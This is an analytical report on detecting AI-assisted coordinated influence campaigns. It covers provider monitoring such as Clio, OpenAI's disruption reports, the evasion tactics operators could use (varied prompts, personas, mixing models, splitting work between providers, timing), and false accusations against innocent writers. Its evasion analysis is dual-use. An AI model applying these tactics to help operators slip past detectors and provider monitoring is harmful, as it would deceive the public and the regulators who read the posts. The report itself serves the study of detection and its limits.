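To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but the test did not measure how well it detects campaigns. Clio could correctly group all 200 congestion requests under "posts supporting a congestion charge" without showing whether one person or 200 residents had made them.

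Tamkin and colleagues also had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was and compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged it. The correlation was 0.71. Both methods judge conversations one at a time, so their agreement doesn't help much in estimating how many campaigns go unnoticed because every conversation looks harmless.

Sampling could also miss a small campaign. Suppose the congestion operator used 200 conversations and the provider analyses a random 1% of all conversations. The sample would contain two of the operator's conversations on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. If the operator asked for twenty posts at a time, the campaign would take only ten conversations, and the chance of missing them all would be 90%. Analysing everything need not be very expensive, since a run on 100,000 conversations cost about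 $49, or roughly $490 per million.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To estimate how much coordinated misuse Clio misses, Anthropic could have staff run mock campaigns from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many Clio finds. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did something similar when they planted fake channels in Telegram data.

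### Comments written in batches

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian and a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

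The same operators also generated social media comments in batches. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the fullest press account of the commenting, reports that the accounts posted in Persian and English, often minutes apart. The operators aimed more than two dozen series of hostile replies at Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news* (2026) adds that some comments promoted articles the operators had placed themselves.

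Few people responded, and many of the likes came from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators measured success by views of the posts they commented on rather than views of their comments, a measure OpenAI calls misleading. OpenAI rated the comments at 2 and the articles at 4 on a six-level scale of how far an influence operation spreads.

Similarity might well have exposed the comments, because batches of hostile replies to one broadcaster form a small, natural group in which a campaign could make up a large share. But the press coverage cites other evidence, including Persian prompts from accounts that seemed to be in Iran, connections disguised through VPNs, letters to editors and internal reports. Neither Antoniuk nor Iran Journal mentions a comparison of the comments' wording or explains what first drew OpenAI's attention. One possible lead was the invented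 name "Michael Harrison", which had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign.

Similarity would probably have been even less useful against the Russian operation, which targeted Latin America through a fake research organisation. Antoniuk reports that people in the region, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of the organisation's published research. Their texts would look independent because different people wrote them. The operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they also used it to update their bosses. This let OpenAI see parts of the operation that readers of its published material couldn't.

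### What operators reveal in their prompts

Other OpenAI investigations produced similar evidence. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, write code for automatic logins, extract usernames and format data for worksheets. Someone with one social media account rarely needs the last three tasks. The users also had ChatGPT edit work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid being caught.

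OpenAI reports that the prompts in a China-linked campaign against US tariffs asked for content that left out China's leader, Xi Jinping, and included only President Trump. Readers of the posts could at most have noticed that Xi never appeared, which is hardly suspicious in a complaint about American tariffs. Another user called the accounts it ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with criticism. Even with that admission, OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

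Providers also depend on outside tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which could see part of the operation that OpenAI could not.

Individual prompts are often ambiguous without such context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a request to translate a text, modify code or create a website may be innocent or part of an abusive operation.

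### Where the provider's records end

When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the model's developer has no record of its use. The state-backed groups behind the agent-run accounts described earlier reportedly used modified open-weight models. If the operator rents the model from a hosting company instead, that company may have records but might not check them for campaigns.

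Operators can also divide the work between providers. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian operators who used OpenAI's models for some content and other companies' AI tools for videos. Dividing the text would weaken similarity evidence. If the congestion operator got 50 posts from each of four providers, each provider could compare only 1,225 pairs. Together they could compare 4,900 of the campaign's 19,900 pairs, and no provider could compare the remaining three quarters or so. Providers could recover those pairs by pooling their data, but they would have to share customers' conversations or at least summaries of them. OpenAI says it shared "threat signals" from the scam case with industry partners, which is a much narrower exchange.

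A provider's monitoring of its own traffic can be incomplete. Anthropic runs the safety version of Clio on only some of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude, and an operator would probably use such a connection to automate a large campaign. Anthropic also excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data.

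A provider doesn't automatically know where a text ends up, but it can search public sites for the exact wording. OpenAI traced many generated comments from an operation it named "Sneer Review" to TikTok and X, and others to Reddit and Facebook. Under one TikTok video, ChatGPT had written every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot, along with the video's subtitles and the channel's name. A search for exact wording would be much less likely to work if the operator edited the comments first, and it can't reach private groups or emails to a regulator.

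### What platforms and researchers can see

Social media platforms and outside researchers have different parts of the evidence:

| Evidence | Model provider | Social media platform | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and unused drafts | For its own models | No | No |
| Published posts | By searching for them | On its own service | Public posts, if access allows |
| Logins and devices behind posting accounts | No | Yes | Rarely |
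| Related posts on other platforms | By searching for them | By searching for them | Public posts, if access allows |

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can request public data, such as posts and their like counts. To get non-public data, a researcher must apply to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security before asking the platform for access. This second route opened on 29 October 2025 and could matter a lot for campaign detection, because researchers could use login records to measure how often a similarity detector wrongly links unconnected people. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

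Researchers have had difficulty getting access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting data too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

These duties apply only to services the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, so the law gives researchers no general right to model providers' records. Anthropic (2026) describes a voluntary alternative, in which three outside groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through Anthropic Insights. The groups could choose their own questions and publish inconvenient results, but they saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

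That format suits the subjects they chose, which were how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. It would not suit a study of coordination, because a researcher would need to know which conversations came from which accounts. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, though these changes affected less than 5% of each study. Outsiders therefore can't use this arrangement to check how many campaigns the safety version finds or misses.

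### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal problems. To find a few coordinated accounts by clustering, a provider has to process the conversations of many people it has no reason to suspect. Software that can find 200 spam accounts asking for search keywords could just as easily find 200 accounts asking for help organising a strike, and a government might demand the list.

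Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse a system like Clio to violate privacy or civil liberties, that personal details might get past its safeguards, and that even anonymous totals could expose something sensitive about a community. In response, they point to the filters in the research version, limits on who can see the data and how long Anthropic keeps it, and Clio's lack of support for analysis by location. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the research version produced no clusters containing private information. For safety work, authorised staff review suspicious clusters in a secure environment, and Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts based on Clio's clusters alone.

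The audit's reassuring results for the research version can't be applied to the safety version, which omits two of the filters and is meant to identify accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also limits its assurance about private information to research and aggregate analysis. Imperial College London's later privacy audit covered the data that Anthropic shared with outside researchers. For safety runs, users mostly have to trust Anthropic's internal rules.

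Clustering can also protect users from mistaken suspicion. Anthropic used Clio and found that its existing classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A provider could intrude less on users' privacy by first looking for accounts linked by payment details or creation times, and clustering only their conversations. It would then miss networks whose accounts were visibly linked only by what they asked for.

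## How far can an operator hide a campaign by varying its output?

Similarity can expose a campaign only if the operator repeats something. An operator can repeat less by varying the posts' wording, ideas, apparent authors, or volume and timing. The table shows how each change on its own affects an investigator's evidence.

| What the operator varies | Evidence this weakens | Evidence this leaves |
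|---|---|---|
| Wording | Copied text, shared phrases | Shared ideas, the order of points, pooled detector scores |
| Ideas | Matches in meaning | The model's writing habits, pooled detector scores, timing |
| Apparent author | Uniform tone and personal details | Shared ideas, timing |
| Volume and timing | Bursts of posts, strong ties between busy accounts, pooled scores for one account | Similarity within a set of posts that the investigator has found some other way |

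Varying the output does not remove evidence outside the text, such as batches of accounts created on the same day, reused profile pictures or login records.

Varying only the wording does little to hide a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted paraphrased campaigns and found that comparing the posts' meanings still detected them, unless each channel also cut the message to one post a day. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that pooled scores can still expose altered text.

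### Asking a model for more variety

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the wording of a request changes how varied the answers are. They asked fifteen models for metaphors about twelve topics, using one plain version of the request and five that asked for originality in some way. Each model answered each version 50 times. All five requests for originality made the answers more varied on average. The most effective one lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.66 to 0.56 when the answers of all fifteen models were pooled.

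The effect on ideas is less clear. For the plain request and two of the others, a language model sorted 100 answers per topic by their main idea, keeping only ideas that appeared at least ten times. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. But among answers that fitted one of the common ideas, the share giving the most common one fell from 48% to 34% under the most effective request.

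If 48% of 200 posts use one idea, at least 0.48², or 23%, of the pairs match, which is about 4,600 pairs. At 34%, the minimum falls to about 2,300. The reduction may be larger, because the share of answers that fitted none of the common ideas roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%. If those answers were all different, the top idea's share of all answers fell from 39% to 18%, and the minimum number of matching pairs fell from about 3,000 to about 650. But some of those answers may have been muddled, and an operator would have to discard them. Schaeffer and colleagues did not determine whether the requests for originality made the answers worse.

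In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse partly to raters' preference for familiar text, and propose a remedy in which the model gives several answers at once and estimates the probability of each. Across poems, stories and jokes, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did, with variety measured as one minus the average cosine similarity. For poems by a 70-billion-parameter model after preference training, switching from ordinary requests to this method raised variety from 24% to 67% of the base model's, which means average similarity fell from 0.89 to about 0.70.

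Readers also found the new method's outputs more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 on average when the jokes came from ordinary requests and 3.01 when they came from the new method. The gain for poems was smaller, from 1.90 to 2.39.

Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers together rather than from the probabilities. Jokes from a plain list already scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers, it covered 87% of the possibilities with probabilities and 93% without them. A small Llama model covered 94% with them and 92% without.

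Asking for a list of posts probably makes them more varied because the model has the earlier posts in its context as it writes each new one. But it also puts the posts in a single conversation, where a provider can read them together. Zhang and colleagues report that quality falls when one request asks for too many answers, so a large campaign would still need many requests. Answers from separate conversations can repeat each other. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from this method as smaller ones and lost less quality, so an operator who avoids providers by running a small model on a home computer would benefit less.

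### Do invented authors write differently?

Another option is to give the model a persona, a description of the person it should write as. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested this with 100 creative-writing tasks and 100 personas. Some personas were detailed, while others gave little more than an occupation. Personas made the wording more varied, mainly in larger models, but the extra detail added almost nothing. Answers to the same task from detailed and short personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. (This comes from a different embedding model than the earlier figures, so it isn't comparable with them.)

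Similarity was higher when the task was longer, with a correlation of 0.36. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. This would be a problem for an operator who wants both tight control of the message and many different voices. But limiting the length of answers reduced repeated phrases more than personas did, and campaign posts are usually short anyway.

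In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whole populations of personas. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes such as age, country and hobbies. They compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real people.

On individual questions, the general-purpose models were nearly as varied as people. Their answers were spread over the equivalent of 3.0 to 3.4 equally popular options out of five, compared with 3.7 for humans. But when Xiao and colleagues looked at all 44 answers together, the personas in seven of the eight models clustered more tightly than real people, leaving many human combinations of traits unrepresented. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped.

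In both model families compared, further training on role-play reduced the share of real participants that the personas resembled. For one Llama model, that share fell from 47% to 16%.

The personas were also exaggerated. In the models that followed their assigned traits most closely, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those assigned a low level. Differences between groups of real people are usually under half a standard deviation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models were told to play people at opposite ends of the scale, but a gap of six standard deviations is still far outside the normal human range.

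Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, that more detailed persona descriptions reduced variety. Personas with only an age and gender gave more accurate predictions than detailed customer profiles.

It's unclear how much of this would show up in a campaign, since answering a personality test is very different from writing a post. A single stereotyped post wouldn't stand out, because plenty of real parents worry about asthma. The stereotypes would be easier to notice in accounts with long histories, or across many posts that all claim to come from parents. Similarly, the YouTube comments that Tripto and colleagues generated from assigned angles looked less varied than human ones only in large sets.

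### Using several models

Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from two models and 0.657 between answers from two people. These figures give a rough idea of how much mixing models helps an operator hide a campaign.

If an operator splits 200 posts evenly between two models, about half of the pairs of posts come from the same model, and the average similarity is about 0.80. With five models it is 0.77. Adding more models brings the average closer to 0.75 but not below it, so mixing models can close only a little over half of the similarity gap between one model's posts and those of a group of people.

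Using very different models helps an operator hide a campaign only slightly. Even the least similar pair of model families had an average similarity of 0.717. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were, and the other eight all involved very small models that wrote incoherently in some languages.

These figures come from plain requests, but an operator could use several models and ask them for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.56 with this combination. That is lower than the 0.657 for people, but the tasks were different, and nobody has collected human metaphors for a fair comparison. The combination might bring average similarity down to a human level, at least on tasks that reward originality.

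### Spreading the posts over twenty sets of ideas

An operator can also plan the ideas instead of leaving them to the model. In the earlier illustration, two campaign posts matched 1 time in 100, so 200 posts produced 199 matching pairs. Suppose the operator spreads the posts evenly over 20 sets of ideas, with no idea in more than one set. Two posts come from the same set 1 time in 20, and those that do still match 1 time in 100. The overall rate is therefore 1 in 2,000, and the expected number of matches falls from 199 to about 10.

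To see 199 matches again, a defender would need 20 times as many pairs, which takes √20, or about 4.5, times as many posts, roughly 900 in total. The defender can't collect that many if the operator stops at 200.

Ten matches would still be suspicious if the defender had only the campaign's posts, because 200 unconnected residents would produce about two. But if the campaign's posts were mixed with 1,000 organic posts, they would add only about eight matches instead of 197, which is no more than a typical chance fluctuation.

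Real campaigns would struggle to meet these conditions. An operator has a reason to use the more persuasive arguments more often. If half of the posts draw on the best set and the other 19 sets share the rest equally, the expected number of matches rises from 10 to about 52. It would also be hard to find 20 non-overlapping sets of reasons to support a congestion charge. Cleaner air, for instance, is hard to separate from children's health.

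### Does one message force the posts to be similar?

A campaign may never be able to hide completely, because its posts must share a message. For example, if only five arguments serve the operator's purpose, at least a fifth of pairs of posts will share an argument, even if the operator minimizes the overlap by using all five equally often.

But real supporters draw on much the same arguments. If unconnected residents who like the congestion charge also have five main reasons, at least a fifth of their pairs will match too. A shared message therefore guarantees similarity, but that similarity isn't always evidence of a campaign. It is good evidence when few outsiders would make the claim independently, as with the invented relief group in *TeleTwin*. For a popular opinion, the evidence has to come from similarities that the message doesn't require, such as giving the same two benefits in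 the same order.

The argument is even weaker when the operator has no specific claim to spread. Someone who wants to create general distrust can complain about a hospital in one post, an election in the next and a bank in a third. A seller of fake engagement may not care what the replies say, as long as there are enough of them. The accounts in Alethea's network that contradicted each other may have belonged to such an operation.

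Every campaign that Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted had a set claim, so their success with comparing meaning doesn't carry over to campaigns without one. A defender would probably have to look at what the accounts do. Fake engagement, for example, has to go to whoever is paying for it, so the accounts will keep replying to the same customers even if every reply is different.

### What variation costs the operator

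Varying the output takes little computing power. An operator that generates 20 candidates for each of 200 short posts, and keeps the best of each 20, would generate 4,000 candidates, or about 160,000 tokens at 40 tokens each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost $1.60.

It is harder for an operator to disguise the output while keeping control of its content. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate people's replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. With a standard setup, a classifier trained on such replies distinguished them from human ones at least 85% of the time. Better methods of generating the replies reduced this to between 70% and 80%, but selecting for a more human style moved the replies further from what the real person had said. Persona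 descriptions and fine-tuning either failed to make the replies more realistic or made them easier to detect.

Pagan and colleagues measured how close the output was to a real person's reply, not how faithfully it conveyed an operator's message. Most of their models were also small, although the one large model did no better. Still, the result suggests an operator can't assume that a more natural post will make the intended point. Training a model for more variety, as in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, requires suitable text, and the role-play results show that the wrong training can reduce variety.

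Varied posts also take longer to check. A copied message needs checking only once, but 200 different posts need 200 checks, which take just over an hour at 20 seconds each. At that rate, a network the size of Alethea's, with 390 posts a day, would need more than two hours of checking every day. The operator could have another model check the posts, but it might miss the kind of mistake that exposed several real campaigns.

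Posting less often reduces the campaign's reach. If a channel cuts its message from four posts a day to one, the operator needs four times as many channels or four times as long to deliver the same number of messages. More accounts cost money and may not work. IntelEye said that about nine in ten of the accounts it bought didn't work.

Almost any operator can easily change the wording of its posts, and can easily spread them out over time when the message isn't urgent. A campaign with a vague aim can also vary its ideas easily, but one promoting a specific claim has to dilute its message or use weaker arguments to do so. A crowd of independent people is the hardest thing to fake, because each person needs a working account with a believable history, and a language model can't supply that just by writing different posts.

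## Who is wrongly flagged, and what changes as ordinary writing uses AI?

Suppose a residents' group emails its members some talking points in favour of the congestion charge, and 200 of them post that evening. Their posts give the same two benefits in the same order, because the email did. All of them name the scheme correctly, and most of the posts appear within three hours. An analyst who measured wording, meaning or timing would find much the same pattern as in the operator's 200 posts, but these posts come from 200 real people saying what they think.

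### Innocent reasons for similar posts

Form letters are an even clearer case, since thousands of people knowingly sign identical text. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, treats the three kinds of comment as separate problems. For mass comments, it recommends software that removes duplicates, and it encourages organisers to file one comment with many signatures, which deals with the repetition without accusing anyone. While ACUS was still drafting its advice, the advocacy group Free Press argued in a statement that comments from the public "must not be treated as the same as fraudulent comments". Free Press welcomed the draft's attempt to tell real comments from fake ones, but warned that it might still portray mass comments as a disruption.

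*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* presents a method for linking accounts that behave in unexpectedly similar ways, whether they are automated or human and their purpose malicious or benign. The method can therefore be correct when it links fans who agree on a hashtag and an hour to make a song trend, or news aggregators that relay the same agency reports. These results become errors only when someone treats coordination as proof of deception.

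People can also sound alike without an organiser. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) examined why a classifier mistook legitimate Twitter communities for influence operations, and found that some errors occurred when people were reacting to real-world events.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured this effect in two Reddit forums where Americans ask questions of conservatives and liberals. They chose 30 political events in advance and compared comments from different threads. In the week of an event and the week after, similarity rose by 1.3 to 2.1 times its typical weekly fluctuation, and it returned to normal by the sixth week. The rise disappeared when Liu and Shu removed the week's main shared topic from the embeddings, so people were writing about the same subject but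 not in the same way. An analyst could try this subtraction on the congestion posts, although Liu and Shu use it to demonstrate the problem and don't claim that it solves it.

A newer innocent source of similarity is a chatbot that many people use for the same task. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Every request went to one model with one set of hidden instructions. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses that gap to compare countries with and without the tool. The paper estimates that the tool generated more than half of the petitions written by people who had access to it. Average cosine similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, from 0.240. Verbs such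 as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in petition titles, where "stop" and "let" had been usual.

These petitioners had their own causes and no common operator. But petitions also became 49% longer, which may explain part of the rise, because some embedding models score longer texts as more alike regardless of content.

### One million accounts

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when campaigns are rare. On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to campaigns, a detector that catches 80% of campaign accounts would correctly flag 800. The table shows how many other accounts it would wrongly flag at three false-positive rates.

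| False-positive rate | Campaign accounts flagged | Organic accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 800 | 165,834 | 0.5% |
| 0.3% | 800 | 2,997 | 21% |
| 0.009% | 800 | 90 | 90% |

The two higher rates come from one Telegram experiment by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, where the rate was 16.6% for a quiet campaign and at most 0.3% for the louder ones. They are only illustrations here. Both describe busy channels, so the rates for individual accounts on another platform could be very different.

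Reaching 90% precision would require roughly the lowest rate, but an experiment with 195 real channels can't establish a rate anywhere near that low. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.009%, an evaluator would have to run the detector on about 33,000 accounts known to be organic without flagging any of them.

Narrowing the search greatly improves precision. If the analyst started with 10,000 accounts that included all 1,000 campaign accounts, the 0.3% false-positive rate would produce only 27 wrong flags, and precision would rise to 97%. At the 16.6% rate, precision would still be only 35%.

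### Why the errors fall on particular people

An average false-positive rate is a poor guide to any one person's risk of being wrongly flagged. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that any useful detector of AI-written essays will wrongly flag some students much more often than others. This is because human writing has no single distribution, as Schnell also argues, and someone grading one essay usually doesn't know how that student normally writes.

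Garland's argument uses the total variation distance, which measures how much two sources of text differ. The rate at which any detector flags AI essays can exceed the rate at which it flags a student's own essays by at most the distance between AI text and that student's writing. If that distance is 0.05, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must also flag at least 75% of the essays the student writes unaided. If 10% of students write like this, the detector will wrongly flag at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%, of honest essays, which is 750 in 10,000.

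A university could instead require that no student face more than a 1% risk of being wrongly flagged. If the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays. Better engineering would not raise either limit, because both come from the overlap between students' writing and AI text.

The mathematics is sound, but Garland chose the 10% and the 0.05 for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values. The evidence for a large overlap is mixed. Garland cites Liang and colleagues' 2023 finding that seven detectors misclassified 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are old, and two newer ones made no mistakes on 200 human texts in the *Synthetic Sources?* test described earlier. If many of those writers wrote very much like AI, a detector that caught all the AI text would almost certainly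 have flagged some of their texts too.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an older OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. Some of the flagged posts may have been written by AI, so this small gap is hard to interpret.

Garland's argument covers detectors that judge one essay from its text alone, but the same inequality applies to sets of messages. Suppose an advocacy group collects 5,000 real signatures on a form letter, and an operator attaches 5,000 stolen names to the same letter. The distance between the two sets of text is zero, so any test that uses only the text and catches 80% of such frauds will also flag 80% of honest letter-writing drives. For messages based on talking points, the distance would be above zero, but possibly only slightly.

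Getting around this limit requires different evidence. Garland suggests that universities look at drafts, hold oral examinations or build a profile of each student's writing over time. A platform could similarly compare an account's recent posts with what the same person wrote years ago. That would help a resident with a long posting history, but not one who opened an account last week to comment on the charge.

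### Estimating AI use without labelling anyone

The risk of wrongly accusing someone also depends on how much ordinary writing now uses AI. Researchers can estimate that share across a collection of texts without deciding which ones AI wrote.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate how much of a collection of text was written by AI. They measured how often each word appears in human sentences and in AI sentences, then treated the collection as a mixture of the two. Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences, and 4% of the collection's sentences. Since 4% is a quarter of the way from 2% to 10%, the estimated AI share is 25%.

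The real method uses many words. For each sentence, it calculates one probability under the human word frequencies, P(x), and another under the AI frequencies, Q(x). If the AI share is α, the probability of the sentence is

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The software multiplies these probabilities over all the sentences and chooses the α that makes the product largest. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the estimates had an error below 3.5% in earlier test cases. The method is useful for comparing groups. *Return of the solo author* (2026) used it to show that, in every field on the preprint server arXiv, papers with several authors contain at least as much AI-modified writing as papers with one author.

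The method needs sample AI text, and the estimate can depend heavily on how researchers prompted the model. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two teams used this approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 35% and 18%.

Counting excess words avoids that problem. In 2025, Kobak and colleagues identified 379 words that had become unusually common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release. One was "these", which Holzwarth and colleagues expected in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022. It appeared in 50%. The 17-point excess is a minimum estimate of AI use, and it is too low partly because AI also helped with abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. AI could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would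 otherwise have lacked it, so 17/67, or 25%, is a better minimum.

This is still a minimum because AI doesn't put "these" in every abstract it edits. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted paper would include one. In simulations, the result was within two percentage points of the true share. They estimate that 89% of complete papers in December 2025 had some AI help. One edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count, so this does not mean AI wrote 89% of the text.

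The estimate's main weakness is its assumption about how people would have written in 2025 without AI. Some may have picked up words from chatbots, while others now avoid "delve" because it looks suspicious. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with the effect of editing text directly with AI. Their estimate is broadly consistent with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which more than 70% of researchers said they used AI for writing help.

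### How much writing involves AI?

Most estimates for other kinds of writing come from running detectors on large samples. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran two detectors on 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also sampled pages of all ages, while *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new websites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives an earlier estimate for Reddit, and *Beyond speculation* (2025) examines collections of disinformation in several languages.

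| Kind of writing | Period | Share with AI involvement | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| New English-language websites | First half of 2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| Web pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Web pages of any age, English | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
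| American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% | *AI use in American newspapers* |
| Reddit posts | January 2022 to July 2024 | 2.5% | *Machines in the Crowd?* |
| Disinformation collections | 2024 | 2.15% | *Beyond speculation* |

The two estimates for web pages of any age, 10% and 24%, are surprisingly far apart, since both studies took pages from the same archive and used the same main detector. The gap is even harder to explain because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Some of the difference may arise because they left out very short pages and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. It is safer to treat the two figures as a range. The studies agree more closely on recent pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

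The disinformation figure is low, and it probably includes many errors. The share that detectors flagged was already 0.93% in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and rose to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in 2024. If most of the 2021 flags were mistakes and the error rate stayed the same, the real increase was a little over one percentage point. Both true and false items included some AI-written text, so its presence was not a sign that an item was false. These data are two years old, and the share may have grown a lot since.

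None of these estimates can show who used AI. In the "crucial" example, AI would have written 2,500 of 10,000 sentences. The word would appear in 250 of those and in 150 of the 7,500 human sentences. If an analyst accused the author of every sentence containing "crucial", 150 of the 400 accusations would be wrong, and 2,250 AI sentences would be missed. The 25% estimate would still be right because it depends only on the totals.

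Even a detector that identified AI use perfectly would be a poor way to find campaigns. Suppose all 1,000 campaign accounts on the imaginary platform use AI, and so do 10% of the others. The detector would flag 100,900 accounts, of which about 1% would belong to campaigns.

Some groups would be overrepresented among the other 99%. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had AI help, compared with 37% of those from countries where most people are. A regulator that discounted AI-written comments could therefore ignore many residents who used a chatbot because they were writing in a second language.

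### Has ordinary writing become more alike?

If people who use AI start to write like each other, similarity detectors will find more matches among innocent users. Several studies have looked for this convergence, but their results depend heavily on how they measured similarity.

An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu rechecked this and found that the original measure mostly tracked comment length. It used embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model that was not trained to compare sentences. Average similarity was 0.904 when Liu and Shu cut comments to 10 words, and 0.968 when they cut the same comments to 150 words. That difference is eight times the effect in the original study.

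Researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political group. This should have removed any real effect of AI, but it reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped getting shorter, which the measure registered as a sudden rise in similarity. Among 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the same measure showed a false rise on technical sites because answers had grown longer.

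After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no increase in similarity attributable to ChatGPT on either platform. This is good evidence against a large change on those platforms by 2024 or 2025. It can't show what happens when AI use is heavy, because only an estimated 2.5% of Reddit posts involved AI.

Liu and Shu list the Change.org study among those where text length could distort the results. They didn't test the embedding model that Corpus and colleagues used, and length affects some models much more than others. Swapping each petition for a random one of the same length, as Liu and Shu did with the Reddit comments, would show how much of the 0.056 remains.

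New websites provide some evidence of convergence in meaning. Dolezal and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.0701 among sites with AI text and 0.0526 among the rest. The first figure is 33% higher, but both are typical of unrelated texts. If 35% of sites use AI, only about 12% of pairs consist of two AI sites, and their extra similarity would raise the overall average by about 0.002. Average similarity in meaning tended to be higher in months with more AI text, but the study covers only 33 months, and two trends can correlate without one causing the other. Similarity in style had no statistically significant relationship with AI use.

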